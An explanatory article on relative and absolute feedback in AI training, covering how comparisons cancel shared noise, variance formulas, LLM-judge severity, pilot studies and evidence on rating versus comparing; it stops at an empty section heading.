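# Relative and absolute feedback in AI training: when a comparison cancels noise and when it changes what is measured

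## What relative and absolute feedback measure

Developers train and test AI systems on feedback, meaning judgments of how good the systems' answers are. Absolute feedback scores each answer on its own against a fixed scale or criterion. Relative feedback compares an answer with a second answer to the same question, the average of several answers, or the output of an older model. Many training runs use both.

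Suppose two raters score answers out of 10. A harsh rater gives two answers to a hard question 4 and 5, and a lenient rater gives two answers to an easy question 8 and 9. The lenient rater's scores are four points higher, but much of that difference may come from the raters and the questions, and the scores alone don't show how much. Both pairs have the same one-point gap. A developer who trains on the absolute scores rewards easy questions and lenient raters along with good answers. Training on the gaps avoids this, but the gaps don't show whether the two answers to the hard question were decent or worthless.

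### What a subtraction removes

A simple observation model describes the example. Each score is a sum:

score = target quality + shared noise + private noise

The target is the quality that the developer wants the feedback to measure, such as the accuracy of a summary. Shared noise is error that raises or lowers the scores of both compared answers by the same amount, for instance through the rater's harshness. Private noise affects one answer's score and not the other's, as when the rater misreads a sentence in one of them. Write q for quality, c for shared noise and e for private noise. Two scores from the same rater on the same question are then

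s₁ = q₁ + c + e₁

s₂ = q₂ + c + e₂

and the difference between them is

s₁ − s₂ = (q₁ − q₂) + (e₁ − e₂).

Subtracting one answer's score from another's removes the noise they share, however large it is. The noise specific to each answer remains, so the difference can be noisier than a single score when the two answers share little noise.

A comparison can also remove part of the quality being measured. Suppose both answers to the hard question contain the same factual error, which should lower each score by three points. That loss is part of both q₁ and q₂, so it cancels along with the rater's harshness. No amount of data on differences can separate shared faults from shared noise, because what counts as noise depends on what the developer wants to measure. A developer who wants to know which of two answers is better can treat the question's difficulty as noise, but for one deciding whether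 to release a medical chatbot, the hard questions on which every answer fails are the main finding.

The shared term can be large. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalysed 6,312 ratings of news summaries from an OpenAI study, in which 15 trained raters had used 7-point scales. They fitted a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool of educational testing. In this model, the log-odds that a summary receives a given grade rather than the grade just below it equal

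quality of the summary − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − a threshold for that rater and grade.

Three raters came out as consistently lenient and three others as mostly severe. The correction also changed the ranking of the summarisation systems. Two systems trained on human feedback moved ahead of both the model with the best raw average and the summaries written by people. The new ranking is less well supported than the differences between raters, because Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted their statistical model to each system separately and the ranking assumes that the separate scales are comparable. They present the work as a proof of concept.

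Their analysis also shows a limit of the simple sum. One rater kept to the middle of the scale, which shrinks the gap between a good answer and a bad one. Subtraction does not restore that gap. A one-point difference from someone who uses only the grades 3 to 5 may mean as much as a three-point difference from someone who uses the whole range.

AI judges differ in severity too. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on the same essays, yet the models' correlations with human marks all fell between .47 and .56. A constant offset does not change a correlation, so a developer who checks a judge only by correlation will miss it. Scores also shifted by up to 133 points between one version of a judge and the next. If a developer changed versions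 halfway through a training run, the system being trained would appear from its raw scores to have suddenly improved or declined.

Calibration can remove a judge's offset without a comparison. When Sunkavalli calibrated each judge on a sample of essays with human marks, the offset disappeared and the scores kept their level. Disagreement over particular essays remained, which is the private noise described above. This noise depends on who is judging. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.28 between how hard summaries remained for people to judge and how hard they remained for language models after a similar correction.

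### The terms of training

Most of the feedback discussed here is used in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses, receives a numerical *reward* for each, and is trained to favour responses that earn more. The model being trained is the *policy*, a distribution over the possible responses to a prompt. A *judge* is the person or model that rates or compares responses. People cannot score every response in a long training run, so the reward usually comes from a *reward model*, which developers train on a smaller set of judgments to score any response.

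A *baseline* is a number that the training algorithm subtracts from the reward. The remainder is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the response did than expected. If a policy's responses to a prompt usually score 6 and one scores 7, that response has an advantage of +1 and the update makes it more likely. A response that scores 5 has an advantage of −1 and becomes less likely.

*Reference* is the general word for whatever stands on the other side of a comparison. It may be another response, a stored answer, a baseline or a *reference model*, which is a frozen model whose probabilities serve as a yardstick for those of the policy. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, describe the usual arrangement. The reference model is in most cases the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises

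reward − β × log(policy's probability of the response ÷ reference model's probability of it),

where β sets how strongly the penalty holds the policy near its starting point.

### Relative feedback need not be ordinal

Discussions of feedback often confuse the distinction between relative and absolute feedback with the one between ordinal and cardinal feedback. Ordinal feedback gives only an order, while cardinal feedback also gives the size of the differences. "Response A is better than response B" is relative and ordinal. A grade of poor, fair or good is absolute but also ordinal, because the distances between the grades are not defined.

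Jiang and colleagues describe relations between outputs as natural for people to express but less informative, and properties of a single output as more informative but harder to collect. In some datasets listed in their survey, annotators also marked how strongly they preferred the winner. Even with that addition, a comparison doesn't show how good or bad either response is on its own. In another dataset from the survey, annotators chose the better response and separately labelled each response as harmless or not. When both responses are harmful, one still wins the comparison, and only the separate label records the harm.

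Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, collected feedback that is relative and cardinal. They showed annotators two responses to a prompt and asked how much they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. To argue for this method, they give an example with three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units, and model B has slightly better style on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is better by 99.6 units overall. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that receives only ordinal comparisons can pick the most preferred model for every possible set of preferences and every possible set of available models. The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a gap from how often people choose each response, but this does not solve the problem. Nearly everyone would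 choose a response without a spelling mistake or a medical error over one with it, so the two gaps would appear similar in size.

Annotators made more than 25,000 judgments of how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with a squared error 56% smaller than a model trained only on which answer annotators preferred. The result shows that the amounts carry a repeatable signal, but not how well money measures quality, because the payments were hypothetical and the test favoured the model trained on amounts. The signal is still relative, since an annotator who would pay five dollars to replace one answer with another may think both are poor.

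### Four signals and what each one loses

Pairwise comparisons, reference models and advantages all depend on a subtraction, unlike absolute ratings. In the table, a "group" is several responses that the policy produces for one prompt.

| Signal | What it subtracts | What cancels | What it no longer shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | The judge's impression of another response to the same prompt | The difficulty of the prompt; the judge's severity and mood | Whether both responses are good or both bad; also the size of the gap, if the judge only names a winner |
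| Reference-model baseline | A frozen model's log-probability, or loss, on the same text | Whatever makes the text likely or unlikely for both models, such as its length or its rare words | Strengths and faults that the policy has in common with the reference model |
| Advantage | The expected reward, for example the average reward of the group | The general level of reward on that prompt | Whether the usual response to the prompt is any good |
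| Absolute rating | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing drops out, but quality stays mixed with severity and difficulty |

How much noise a comparison cancels depends on how well the reference matches the response. Subtracting the average reward over all recent prompts removes the general level of the rewards but not the effect of each prompt's difficulty. Subtracting the average for a group of responses to the same prompt removes that effect too, but the advantages are then zero both when every response in the group is right and when every response is wrong.

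### Origins

The analysis of comparisons is older than computing. In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, considered an observer who compares specimens of handwriting. The apparent excellence of a specimen varies from one look to the next around a usual value, S. With σ for the spread of this variation and r for the correlation between the variations of two specimens in the same judgment, the law is

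S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

Here x₁₂ is the share of judgments that the first specimen wins, converted into standard deviations. If both spreads equal 1 and the first specimen wins 84% of the time, x₁₂ is about 1. The distance between the specimens is then about 1.4 if their variations are independent, and 1 if the correlation r is 0.5. When the variations move together, a smaller real difference produces the same share of wins.

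An observer's generous mood was Thurstone's everyday example of what makes r positive, since the observer then sees more excellence than usual in both specimens. Contrast makes r negative because an unusually fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse, which exaggerates the difference. This error comes from putting the two side by side, so separate ratings need not contain it. Thurstone judged the effect slight for complex material such as handwriting and often set r to zero for convenience. The scale's zero point was also arbitrary. One specimen serves as the origin, so the method can place every specimen relative to the others without showing that any of them is good.

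Baselines arose from a different problem, that of training a network on a single reward number. In the algorithms that Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, analysed, each weight changes by

learning rate × (reward − baseline) × eligibility,

where the eligibility measures how a change in the weight alters the log-probability of the output. One choice of baseline, which Williams credited to Richard Sutton's work of 1984, is a running average of past rewards. Williams proved that the subtraction does not bias the estimate of the direction in which expected reward rises, provided that the baseline does not depend on the output it helps to score. The target therefore stays the same, even though a single advantage does not reveal the level of the reward. Comparison labels come with no such guarantee, because once an annotator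 has recorded only a winner, the level is missing from the data. The proof did not show which baseline works best, and Williams said so.

In the essay *Optimizing with comparisons*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano applies the case for comparisons to AI supervision. He argues that a person who must rate an action between 0 and 1 often has no absolute sense of how good it is, since that depends on what the system can do and what the alternatives were. The rater could try to spread the ratings over the whole scale. But the ratings must then reflect slight differences in quality, or the system gains nothing from small improvements, and they must also stay extremely consistent from one judgment to the next. These demands conflict, and even ratings that meet both on average will add noise that a direct comparison avoids. Christiano expects the advantage to be greatest early in training,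 when all the outputs are bad and hard to tell apart on an absolute scale.

The argument from noise depends on a person making smaller errors when looking at two actions together than when rating them separately. This is an empirical claim, and Christiano's essay reports no measurements. We might expect it to hold because the two judgments share noise, but Thurstone's contrast effect is a reason for doubt. The essay also discusses comparisons that run in a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, which can't be placed on a single scale of quality.

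Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a reward model on human comparisons. People watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games and chose the better clip. The researchers found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also replaced the people with a program that knew the true reward, and trained reward models on either its comparisons or its exact scores. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, and neither format was consistently better on Atari. Because the program made no rating errors, this test shows that comparisons can be easier for a reward model to learn from, but not whether they reduce noise in human ratings.

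Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned rewards to an average of zero because comparisons don't determine their absolute level, just as comparisons had left Thurstone's scale without a natural origin. The shift did no harm in their experiments because all the episodes had the same length, so adding a constant to every reward could not change which behaviour was best. The missing level does matter to anyone who uses a reward to judge whether a response is accurate or safe enough to send. Every use of a reference therefore raises the question of whether subtracting it removed only noise or also part of the target.

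## Testing whether a comparison will cancel the noise

Before training starts, a developer can estimate how much noise a subtraction would remove from the correlation between the scores of the two items they plan to compare. A small trial with the intended prompts and judges is enough to estimate that correlation.

### The variance of a difference

The variance of a score is its average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The covariance of two scores is the average product of their distances from their means. It is positive when the scores tend to be high together and low together. Let A and B be two scores, each measured from its own mean. Then

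(A − B)² = A² + B² − 2AB,

and averaging both sides gives

Var(A − B) = Var A + Var B − 2 Cov(A, B).

The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. If both scores have the same variance σ², their covariance is ρσ² and the formula becomes

Var(A − B) = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

With quality held fixed, the scores of two answers to the same prompt vary because of shared noise, with variance κ², and private noise, with variance τ² for each answer. Each score therefore has variance κ² + τ². Only the shared noise contributes to the covariance, so the correlation is ρ = κ² ÷ (κ² + τ²), and the variance of the difference is 2τ².

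### Estimating a gap or cleaning up one score

How high ρ must be depends on what the developer wants to know. To estimate the gap in quality between two systems, the developer needs two scores in any case. If the systems answer different prompts for different raters, the errors are independent and the difference has variance 2σ². If they answer the same prompts for the same raters, the variance is 2σ²(1 − ρ). Using the same prompts and raters therefore reduces the variance whenever ρ is positive, which is why evaluators usually give competing models the same questions.

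Reducing the noise in a single response's score is harder. Left alone, the score has a variance of σ². Subtracting a reference score removes the shared noise but adds the reference's private noise, so the variance becomes 2σ²(1 − ρ). This is smaller than σ² only if ρ exceeds 1/2, which means the shared noise must have a larger variance than the private noise.

The table works through two cases in which the prompt's difficulty is the only shared noise.

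| | Strong prompt effect | Weak prompt effect |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the prompt effect | 2 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of the private noise | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation ρ | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Variance of one score alone | 5 | 1.25 |
| Variance of a difference, same prompt | 2 | 2 |
| Variance of a difference, different prompts | 10 | 2.5 |

Subtracting a reference cuts the variance of a single response's score from 5 to 2 with the strong prompt effect, but raises it from 1.25 to 2 with the weak one. Even with the weak effect, a developer who wants to measure the gap between two systems should use the same prompts for both, because doing so lowers the variance of the gap from 2.5 to 2.

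If the two scores have different variances, subtracting B from A helps when 2 Cov(A, B) is larger than Var B. This condition is easier to meet when B is the score of a stored reference answer, averaged over many judges, than when B is one judge's single score of a fresh answer.

### Partial subtraction and averaged references

A developer can also subtract only part of the reference's score. Statisticians call a quantity used in this way a *control variate*. The adjusted score is

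A − b × (B − average of B over all prompts),

and subtracting the reference's average leaves the overall level of the scores unchanged. With equal variances, the adjusted score has variance σ²(1 + b² − 2bρ). This is smallest when b = ρ, where it equals σ²(1 − ρ²). With unequal variances, the best coefficient is Cov(A, B) ÷ Var B.

In the strong case above, b = 0.8 reduces the variance to 1.8, slightly below the 2 left by full subtraction. In the weak case, b = 0.2 reduces it from 1.25 to 1.2. The best coefficient never adds noise, but a gain this small may not justify the work of producing and scoring the references. A coefficient estimated from a few prompts will also have some error.

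Averaging several references is often more effective. If m references have independent private noise, their average has private variance τ²/m, and the difference between the response's score and that average has variance

τ²(1 + 1/m).

With τ² = 1, the variance is 2 for one reference, 1.25 for four and about 1.08 for twelve. The correlation needed to break even falls from 1/2 to 1/(m + 1). In the weak case, four references exactly break even and a fifth produces a gain. The variance never falls below τ², because no reference can cancel the response's private noise. If the references share a fault, for instance because one model wrote them all, the formula fails, since adding more references does not average that fault out.

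### A pilot study

To estimate ρ, Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, offers a suitable method, a small "crossed" trial that combines all the factors that will vary in real use. For a planned subtraction, it could run as follows:

1. Draw prompts at random from the set intended for training or testing, for example 40 of them.
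2. Collect several responses to each prompt, from the policy and from any model that will supply references.
3. Have each of several judges score every response.
4. Repeat the scoring, with the same instructions and with reworded ones.
5. Split the variance of the scores into parts for prompts, judges, responses and repeats, and compute ρ from the parts that two compared responses would share.
6. Check the shared part against trusted labels, then choose between the raw score, full subtraction, partial subtraction and an average of several references.

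Repeated calls can make an AI judge look more reliable than it is. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) collected about 350,000 judgments from nine AI judges, but the service handling the calls at first returned a stored copy for 99.8% of the repeats, so the judges appeared perfectly consistent. Even without stored copies, agreement between repeats can mean little. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a repeat reliability of 1.000 in a pilot on 20 responses, but a poor judge could also achieve this by giving the same bad scores twice, so the study varied the wording of the scoring instruction. Stored copies need not distort ρ, since the noise of the one real call still shows up as differences between responses, but they hide how much a developer could gain by averaging several calls.

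Analysis of variance or a mixed-effects model can split the variance in step 5. If the prompts' average scores vary more than the scatter among responses would produce by chance, the excess is prompt variance. The table shows an invented result.

| Source of variation | Variance | If one judge scores both responses | If different judges score them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the prompt | 1.5 | Cancels | Cancels |
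| Severity of the judge | 0.6 | Cancels | Remains |
| A judge's reaction to a particular prompt | 0.3 | Cancels | Remains |
| Quality of the response | 0.6 | Remains | Remains |
| A judge's reaction to a particular response | 0.4 | Remains | Remains |
| Differences between repeated calls | 0.6 | Remains | Remains |

The total variance is 4.0. When the same judge scores both responses, the scores share 2.4 of it, so ρ is 0.6 and subtraction helps. The noise in a single score is 3.4, which excludes variance in the response's own quality. Subtraction reduces the noise to 2.6, including 0.6 from the varying quality of the reference. When different judges score the two responses, the scores share only 1.5, so ρ is about 0.38 and subtraction raises the noise from 3.4 to 4.4. If a single judge scores the entire run, the judge's severity is constant and adds no variance, so ρ is 0.53, barely enough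 to justify one reference.

Measurements on real benchmarks show why the pilot should include the interactions. Messing analysed a safety benchmark with three AI judges and 141 responses. The judges' overall leniency accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the benchmark's average score, and their disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Having one judge compare two responses cancels that judge's leniency, but not its reaction to a particular response. Anand found a similar pattern on questions from MT-Bench, a conversational benchmark. The variance between systems was 0.044 on a 5-point scale, while the variance in how systems fared on particular questions was 0.286. Using more questions averages out this question-specific variation, but not a judge's taste for one system's style, which affects that system's score on every question.

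### Checking whether the shared part is noise

A high ρ shows that the scores of two responses share a lot of variance, but the shared part may be quality. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measures ρ and tests what happens when a developer subtracts the shared part. It uses responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Across 18 reward models and AI judges, between 45% and 65% of the variance in scores was between prompts, compared with 26% for the human ratings.

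Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then subtracted from each score the average score of 12 reference responses to the same prompt. With 12 references, the break-even correlation is 1/13, or about 0.08, so the variance formula strongly favours subtraction. They kept the top 30% of responses across all prompts. For all six reward models in the main test, humans rated these responses 0.07 to 0.33 points lower than those selected by raw score. When they used a separate set of prompts to choose how much of the reference score to subtract, the best amount was zero in all but one case.

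The reason is that some prompts had better answers than others. The reward models' average scores for each prompt correlated with the average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58, so the subtraction removed information about quality. It could not change the ranking of answers to the same prompt, so a developer who needs only that ranking would have lost nothing. Step 6 of the pilot is meant to catch this problem. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, the human ratings hardly varied between prompts, but differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the six reward models' scores. A prompt effect that doesn't appear in the human ratings is much more likely to be noise.

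### Errors that survive the subtraction

The formulas assume that shared noise adds the same number of points to both scores. Subtraction therefore cannot correct for a judge who stretches or compresses the scale, such as the rater who kept to the middle grades. If each response is scored by a different judge and the two judges stretch the scale differently, part of the prompt effect also remains in the difference, because a prompt that lowers one score by 2 points may lower the other by only 1.

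Part of the apparent disagreement between judges comes from this stretching. In Anand's tests of five open-weight judges, disagreement across model families was 2.92 times as large as disagreement within them. Correcting for how each judge uses the scale reduced the ratio to 2.17. Another remedy is the statistical model in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), which treats several wordings of the instruction as distorted measurements of the same quality. Each wording has its own distortion parameters, and two wordings are enough to estimate the quality.

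Score ceilings cause a related problem. Suppose two answers deserve 9 and 7 out of 10, and a lenient judge adds 2 points to each. The better answer can rise only to 10, so the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models scored pairs of answers to 29 questions, and the average scores were 9.3 and 9.4. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, so the small gap is not itself an error, but scores this high leave little room for a better answer to score higher.

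A bias that affects only one of the two responses does not cancel. If a judge favours length, a long response keeps its bonus when the developer subtracts the score of a short one. Anand measured correlations of 0.21 to 0.25 between the length of a response and its score on the same question in three public benchmarks. Length accounted for 13% to 17% of the variance between systems. Anand's own questions, which set explicit limits on format and length, brought the correlation to about zero. The pilot would not expose a length bias if all the judges had it, because a shared preference looks like a difference in quality. To detect it, the developer needs outside labels, or pairs of responses that differ in length but not in content.

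### When the judge compares directly

A judge can also look at both responses and name the better one, without giving either a score. Whether this is more accurate depends on how large the judge's errors are in each task. Suppose that separate scores have independent errors with standard deviation σ_abs. The difference between two scores then has an error of √2·σ_abs. If the errors are normally distributed, the scores put the better response first with probability

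Φ(quality gap ÷ (√2·σ_abs)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. If a direct comparison has an error of σ_comp, the judge picks the better response with probability Φ(quality gap ÷ σ_comp). Direct comparison is therefore more accurate when

σ_comp < √2·σ_abs.

This condition assumes that the two scores share no noise. If one judge scores both responses to a prompt, subtracting the scores already removes part of the error, so σ_comp must be below σ_abs·√(2(1 − ρ)). In the earlier case with the strong prompt effect, σ_abs is about 2.2. The comparison would need an error below 1.4 to beat the difference between two scores for the same prompt, but an error below 3.2 would be enough if the scores were independent.

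*Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method in which a model's responses compete with those of other models. The paper derives the condition for independent scores and reports that comparison reduced noise 4.5-fold. The noise measurement used 1,086 pieces of creative writing, which experts graded from 1 to 5. The language model Qwen3-14B-Instruct scored the pieces and also compared them in pairs.

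The model was a very poor scorer. When the experts' grade rose by one point, its score rose by only 0.028 points on average, and the grades explained 0.3% of the variation in its scores (R² = 0.003). To express the noise in units of the experts' grades, Zhao and colleagues divided it by that slope, which gave an error of 35.65 grade points for the difference between two scores. This was about 4.5 times the error for direct comparison, which was 7.85.

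The ratio is unstable because its denominator is so close to zero. With 1,086 pieces and this R², the slope is only about 1.8 standard errors from zero, so the data are compatible with no relation, which would make the error of the scores infinite. A slope at the upper end of the 95% range would lower the ratio to about 2.

The comparisons were poor too. When the experts' grades differed by one point, the model chose the better piece 55.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Under the same formulas, an error of 35.65 corresponds to 51.1%, so the 4.5-fold reduction in noise improves accuracy by four percentage points. Accuracy should also rise with the gap, reaching about 69% at four points if the error is 7.85, but the model managed 56.2%, on only 53 pairs. The estimate of σ_comp was 7.85, 5.80, 8.13 and 25.53 at gaps of one, two, three and four points, so the claimed ratio changes to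 6.1, 4.4 and 1.4 at the three larger gaps. The condition for preferring comparison held at every gap, but the experiment shows only that one weak judge was slightly better at comparing than at scoring. A developer with a more capable judge would have to measure both errors again.

Anand's results make a better case for comparison. Four judges compared each of 12 systems with a fixed opponent on 24 questions, in both orders of presentation. Anand calculated how reliably a single judge could tell the systems apart if it had unlimited questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the result was 0.986 for comparisons and 0.600 to 0.792 for scores under a general rubric. Part of this gap may come from the choice of judges, because scoring reached 0.798 to 0.929 when Anand left out the older and weaker judges. These figures measure agreement between judges, not whether the judges were right.

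Showing two responses together also introduces errors that scoring them separately avoids. In Anand's comparisons, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The size of this effect differed between systems, so a developer cannot correct for it by subtracting a constant. In Yagubyan's experiment, which repeated each comparison 50 times, an average of 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that question. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability. A pilot for a judge that compares responses should therefore include both orders and repeated verdicts.

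### The economics of relative pay

Economists studying wages met the same trade-off. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) considered workers whose measured output depends on their own contribution, a private error and an error common to everyone doing the same job, which might come from a biased supervisor or a bad year for the firm. If the firm pays each worker by output, the relevant variance is the sum of the common and private variances. If it pays a prize to whichever of two workers has the higher measured output, the common error drops out and the relevant variance is twice the private variance. The contest is therefore less noisy when the common variance exceeds the private variance, which is again the condition ρ > 1/2.

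Lazear and Rosen also considered a contest against a fixed standard. If workers share no common error, this contest has half the noise variance of a contest against another worker, because the standard adds no noise. But in a bad year, the firm cannot tell whether a worker missed the standard through lack of skill or because everyone's output fell.

Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, extended the analysis to any number of workers and to the best possible individual contracts. They describe an opponent as a randomly varying standard, which helps when its variation closely follows the worker's own luck and harms otherwise. They proved that individual contracts are better when there is no common shock and that a tournament is better when the common shock varies enough. With enough workers, the best tournament serves the employer as well as observing the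 shock directly. Averaging more references has a similar benefit, because private errors contribute little to the average of a large group.

In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1981) showed that relative evaluation is useful only for the information it extracts and concluded that "Competition per se is worthless." Green and Stokey note that, for the common shocks Holmstrom studied, a group's average output contains all the available information about the shock. An employer can therefore set pay from a worker's own output and that average, without ranking anyone.

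Workers can respond to relative pay in ways that the variance formula leaves out. Gibbons and Murphy (1989), in *Relative Performance Evaluation for Chief Executive Officers*, list incentives to sabotage colleagues, collude with them to work less, and seek jobs among inept co-workers. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, showed that smaller pay differences reduce the incentive to be uncooperative. Gibbons and Murphy nevertheless found relative evaluation in practice, with chief executives' pay rising with their own firm's performance and falling as the industry and the market did better, other things being equal.

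People can choose a reference that serves their own interests. Bloomfield, Guay and Timmermans (2021) describe an algorithm that constructs a plausible peer group for any firm, and compare these groups with the ones firms used to set executives' pay. Most firms' choices were consistent with filtering out common risks. Some firms picked peers that filtered less well, which the researchers link to executives extracting more pay than they should. Similarly, a developer who chooses the opponent a model is compared against can raise the reported win rate by picking a weaker one, without improving the model.

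## Collecting judgments by rating or by comparing

A developer who knows which noise dominates still has to decide whether to ask judges to score each response or to choose between two. Scores seem more useful, since the developer can work out from two scores which response won but can't recover the scores from a single verdict. The data-processing inequality in information theory formalizes this argument: processing data cannot add information to it. If the inequality applied here, direct comparisons could never be more accurate than comparisons derived from scores.

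### Why converted ratings are not comparisons

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this argument with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each task had between 8 and 25 items and 100 participants, who were randomly assigned either to estimate a number for every item or to choose the item with the larger number in each pair. The researchers converted the estimates into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers by the same person was higher, and counted a tie as half an error.

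| Task | Error, direct comparison | Error, derived from ratings | Median time, comparing | Median time, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Area of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Age of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
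| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so for those two tasks the "error" is the rate at which participants disagreed. Direct comparison did better on every task and took less time. Its advantage ranged from two percentage points for taglines to 29 for distances, where the derived comparisons were barely better than guessing.

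Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare two things by scoring each and then subtracting. The data-processing inequality applies to one fixed set of data, but the two questions produce different data. Someone looking at two circles can see which is larger without estimating what fraction of a box each one fills. Differences in how severely people rate can't explain the result, because each derived comparison used two numbers from the same person. Comparing must have reduced the private noise, including the error in turning an impression into a number. If all the pairs of circles had been equally far apart in size, error rates of 6% and 18% would mean that the difference between two estimates was about 1.7 times as noisy as a direct comparison.

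A comparison still carries less information than a score, since it has only two possible outcomes. Shah and colleagues therefore also asked how accurately each format lets a researcher estimate the quality of d items from n judgments. With scores whose noise has variance σ², the best achievable squared error per item is dσ²/n. With comparisons the error scales the same way with d and n, so which format is more accurate depends on their noise levels. The theory can't be used to calculate the noise levels at which comparisons become more accurate, because the upper and lower bounds on their error differ by a factor of at least 400,000. The paper's practical advice is to collect a few judgments in both formats on items whose true values are known, and measure the noise.

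Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, asked whether comparisons would keep their advantage if they were as biased as ratings. In their model, a rater distorts the true rewards in a way that preserves their order but changes the distances between them. Squaring, for example, turns rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 into 0.01 and 0.04, which shrinks the gap from 0.1 to 0.03. If comparisons are free of this distortion and follow the Bradley–Terry model, learning from them provably converges on the best policy. The standard method of learning from distorted ratings can fall short of the best policy by a constant amount, however many ratings it receives.

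Ji and colleagues then applied the same distortion to the comparisons. For a single situation with two possible actions and rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that

ratings needed ÷ comparisons needed < 0.25σ²,

where σ² bounds the variance of the noise in the ratings. Ratings therefore need fewer samples whenever σ² is at most 4, which allows a standard deviation twice as wide as the whole reward scale. At σ = 1, fewer than a quarter as many ratings are enough.

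In the theorem, both formats have the same bias but different noise. Under Ji and colleagues' scaling of the Bradley–Terry model, a person comparing the worst possible action with the best picks the better one only 73% of the time, and most annotators would surely do better than that. The result therefore shows only that the mathematics of comparison doesn't guarantee an advantage, not that ratings are preferable in practice. Shah and colleagues measured an advantage for comparisons in judging circles and distances, but a developer would have to measure again for long written answers.

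### When the second answer changes the criterion

Unlike the area of a circle, a chatbot's answer has several qualities to judge. It can be accurate but dull, or lively but off the point, and seeing a second answer may change which of these qualities the annotator notices.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of feedback on responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Annotators rated single responses from 1 to 7 and, independently, chose the better of two responses or called them equal. The ratings implied the same verdict as the comparison for only 40.6% of the 500 pairs that people judged and 42% of the 42,000 pairs that the language model GPT-3.5 judged.

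Most of this disagreement involves ties. In 45% of the pairs that people judged, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of the pairs people judged and 8.9% of those GPT-3.5 judged. Even these reversals may be mostly ordinary noise, because changing the format produced about as much disagreement as changing the annotator. Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half credit if only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, agreement between ratings and comparisons was 63.1%.

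The evidence that the criterion itself changed comes from annotators' explanations. In one case, people who compared two responses chose the denser one and found the other dull, while raters marked the denser one down for its density and for straying from the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, with raters favouring dense responses and people who compare favouring accurate ones. A few explanations can show that criteria shift between formats, but here they don't show a consistent direction.

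The format also affected how much a model seemed to improve. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca. People then compared the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model. Alpaca's win rate rose from 33.9% without selection to 39.2% with the rating-trained reward model and 45.1% with the comparison-trained one. When people rated the answers instead, the rating-trained model raised the win rate by 5 points and the comparison-trained one by 4.3. More than half of the apparent gain from training on comparisons therefore appeared only when the evaluators also compared answers.

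Psychologists had studied such reversals long before. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was the intact one, but people who saw both offered more for the larger one. Hsee argued that a torn cover is easy to judge alone, while the number of entries is hard to judge without another number to compare it with.

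An annotator may not notice that an AI answer omits a drug interaction until they compare it with one that mentions it. But users normally read only one answer, so a slight difference in polish that decides a comparison might never matter to them. Which format, rating or comparing, better measures what the developer wants depends on whether the developer cares about the qualities people overlook in a single answer.

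### How machine translation changed its mind

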